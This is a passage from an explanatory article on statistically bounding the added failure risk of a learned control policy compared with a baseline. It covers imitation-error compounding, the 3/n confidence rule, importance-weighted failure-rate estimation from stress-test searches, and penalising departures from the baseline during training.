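This applies to costs that add up step by step. A crash that ends the episode counts only once, so the learned policy can't raise the probability of a crash by more than the chance that it disagrees with the baseline at least once. That chance is one in 1,000 here, and it only doubles when the episode is twice as long. Compounding affects how many of those disagreements end in a crash.

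How much errors compound depends on the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can ask the expert for advice during training. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the problem as milder when both states and actions are discrete, and cites a result that changing the training objective alone can remove the harmful effect of episode length.

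Errors can be much worse with continuous actions, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that they can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. The stability proof for the power converter still holds because it applies to one particular network, whereas the exponential result describes what can happen in general. The 2025 paper also finds that expert data covering enough different situations prevents this exponential growth, even in an unstable system.

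Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds, gradually passing control from the expert to the learned policy. They tested it on a racing game and Mario Bros. A tester could pass control from a baseline in the same way and record the disagreements that appear as the learned policy makes more of the decisions.

### What a clean record proves

If a tester finds no disagreement in n independent episodes, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the probability p that an episode contains one is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The rule follows from the chance of seeing no disagreement in n episodes, which is (1 − p)ⁿ and falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

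If the policies never disagree in 10,000 episodes, the upper limit on the probability of disagreement in an episode is therefore about 3 in 10,000. By the shared-randomness bound, this is also a limit on how much riskier the learned policy can be than the baseline.

An upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the added risk is far too weak for aviation. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a simulated aircraft collision avoidance system that failed in about 2 in 100,000 encounters. A replacement with an added risk of 3 in 10,000 would fail about 14 times as often, but could have about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 episodes without a disagreement. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take 3 billion episodes without a disagreement.

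The rule also requires the episodes to be independent and drawn from the conditions of real use. The 10,000 episodes might be 100 small variations on each of 100 starting situations. If disagreement depends mostly on the starting situation, the amount of evidence is closer to that from 100 independent episodes, and the limit is closer to 3%.

Looking at disagreements separately saves computing time but doesn't by itself strengthen the evidence. Suppose 200 of 10,000 episodes contain a disagreement and none of the 200 ends in a failure that the baseline avoids. The rule gives a limit of 3/200, or 1.5%, for those episodes. They make up 2% of the total, so the limit on the added risk is 3 in 10,000, the same as from counting all 10,000 pairs of outcomes. Only the 200 episodes with a disagreement need a second run, because the learned policy's result in the other 9,800 is already known to match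 the baseline's.

### Turning search results into rates

When failures are this rare, testers use a directed search to find them, so the failures they find are not a random sample. Corso and colleagues treat finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks. They note that the last is important for certification.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a measured collision rate can depend on how the simulated errors are chosen. The paper tests the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, while errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with ordinary random errors, the truck never collided, which puts the 95% upper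 confidence limit on its collision rate at 0.15%. When adaptive stress testing chose the errors, the truck collided in 94.6% of 300 runs.

The 94.6% measures how good the search is at causing collisions. While tuning the search, Warner and colleagues changed one setting that controls how fast its algorithm learns. The collision rate in 300 training runs went from 3% to 96% and back to 3%, although the truck and the model of the errors stayed the same. Another search method, which generates more varied scenarios, produced nine collisions in 300 runs. None of these figures estimates the truck's collision rate.

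Importance weighting can recover a rate if the tester knows how strongly the search favoured each scenario. Let p be a scenario's probability in real use and q its probability under the search. Each failure then counts not as 1 but as

w = p / q

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. For a scenario with many steps, the weight is the product of the ratios for each step's disturbance.

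Suppose a strong gust hits a drone in 1 flight in 1,000, but the search adds one to half of its runs. Both policies face the same disturbances, so each pair of runs needs only one weight. That weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 with a gust and 0.999/0.5 ≈ 2 without one. In 1,000 pairs, the learned policy crashes and the baseline doesn't in 100 of the 500 pairs with a gust, and in none of the others. The estimated probability of such a crash is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 2 in 10,000. An ordinary random sample of 1,000 flights would contain only about one gust.

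If the learned policy also crashes in one run without a gust, that single crash adds 2/1,000 to the estimate, ten times as much as the other 100 crashes together. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that such uneven weights, which arise when the search concentrates on the wrong scenarios, make estimates inaccurate. If the search never generates some type of failure, no weighting can add it to the estimate.

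Delecki and colleagues developed a search meant to avoid this, in which a neural network chooses each disturbance based on the current state. In each round, the search generates new scenarios, tends to keep those that are both close to failure and likely in real use, and retrains the network on them. They tested it on four simulated systems, using 10 million ordinary runs of each to estimate the true failure rate. Each method had 50,000 runs, in which ordinary sampling would produce only one to three failures on average. The table gives the average error over ten trials, as a share of the true rate. The cross-entropy method is an older search that ignores the current state.

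| System | Ordinary sampling | Cross-entropy method | Delecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| Keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to either side, but the cross-entropy search covered only one. Its estimates were about half the true rate and varied little between trials, so repeating the search would have made a tester more confident in a wrong answer. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a limited number of samples, which would give weighted estimates a guarantee similar to the 3/n rule.

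The 28 failures found for ACAS X cannot be weighted this way, because the tree search returned only its highest-scoring runs rather than sampling from a known distribution. The value of p is also an assumption. Warner and colleagues used the largest sensor errors that a safety specification would permit, rather than measuring the truck's real errors, and they expect a sensor that meets the specification to do at least as well. Weighting their collisions would therefore give a rate for that specification rather than for a truck on the road.

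### What disagreement cannot show

The shared-randomness bound starts from the baseline's failure rate, which disagreement does not measure. If both policies fail in 1% of episodes and never disagree, comparing them reveals no problem. Agreement is especially weak evidence of safety when engineers trained the learned policy to copy the baseline, because a good copy also reproduces the baseline's mistakes. Two systems built separately are less likely to make the same mistakes.

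When both policies fail, it can be hard to tell whether the failure was avoidable. Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine collisions from their second search as unavoidable because stopping in time would have required harder braking than the truck can manage. But on average, the required braking did not exceed that limit until 0.23 seconds before impact. An earlier reaction might have prevented some of the four collisions, but Warner and colleagues did not test this by running a second driver through the same scenarios.

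A disagreement can also occur because the baseline is wrong. Warner and colleagues ran the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following other traffic, in the same kind of random test, and it collided in 40.1% of runs. If a tester used it as the baseline for the commercial planner, the planner would be right in many of the disagreements.

For the same reason, a search for failures of the learned policy alone gives only half of the answer. The full difference in risk is

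P(only the learned policy fails) − P(only the baseline fails)

In the earlier example, 1 in 500 disagreements led to a failure only under the learned policy. Suppose another 1 in 200 leads to a failure only under the baseline. With disagreements in 2% of episodes, the learned policy causes 4 new failures in 100,000 episodes and prevents 10, so it is safer overall. The 4 new failures are still worth fixing, and they may affect people who would have been safe under the baseline.

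### Penalising every departure from the baseline

Developers can limit the risk during training by penalising the learned policy whenever its action differs from the baseline's. By the first bound, a policy that disagrees with the baseline in at most 0.1% of episodes can raise the failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if nobody knows which disagreements are dangerous.

Kakade and Langford give a further argument for staying close. A new policy may choose better actions in the states that the current policy visits, but those actions can lead to other states where it does worse. They therefore mix the two policies, following the new one in only a small fraction α of decisions. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the new policy's average advantage over those states is A, setting

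α = (1 − γ)A / 4R

guarantees an improvement of at least A²/8R. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and A = 0.1, the mixture follows the new policy in one decision in 400, and the guaranteed improvement is 0.00125. That is very slow progress, but with a complete switch the theory could not rule out a serious loss. *Muesli* (2021) makes a similar case for keeping a new policy's action probabilities close to the previous ones, since performance can fall if the policy starts to visit a state more often without having trained there.

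The main objection is that the bound also limits improvement, because a policy that rarely departs from the baseline can't be much safer than it. If developers held a planner so close to the Intelligent Driver Model that the two disagreed in at most 1% of episodes, the planner would still collide in at least 39% of the runs in that truck test. A penalty on all departures also discourages harmless ones, such as braking earlier than necessary. The size of a departure can also be a poor predictor of the harm it does, as it was for the power converter.

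Kakade and Langford make each mixture the starting point for the next update, so many small steps away from the original policy can add up to a large improvement. Small risks can add up in the same way. If each of 20 updates changes the policy's actions in 0.1% of episodes, the last version may disagree with the first in up to 2%, and a tester who compares only neighbouring versions would miss this.

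A more selective penalty would use the bracketed term in the lemma to penalise only departures that raise the probability of failure. This would leave the learned policy free to improve on the baseline, but it requires a good estimate of the risk after each action, including in states the baseline rarely visits. Without such an estimate, penalising every departure is reasonable if the baseline's failure rate is acceptable, but makes little sense if the developers are replacing the baseline because it fails too often.
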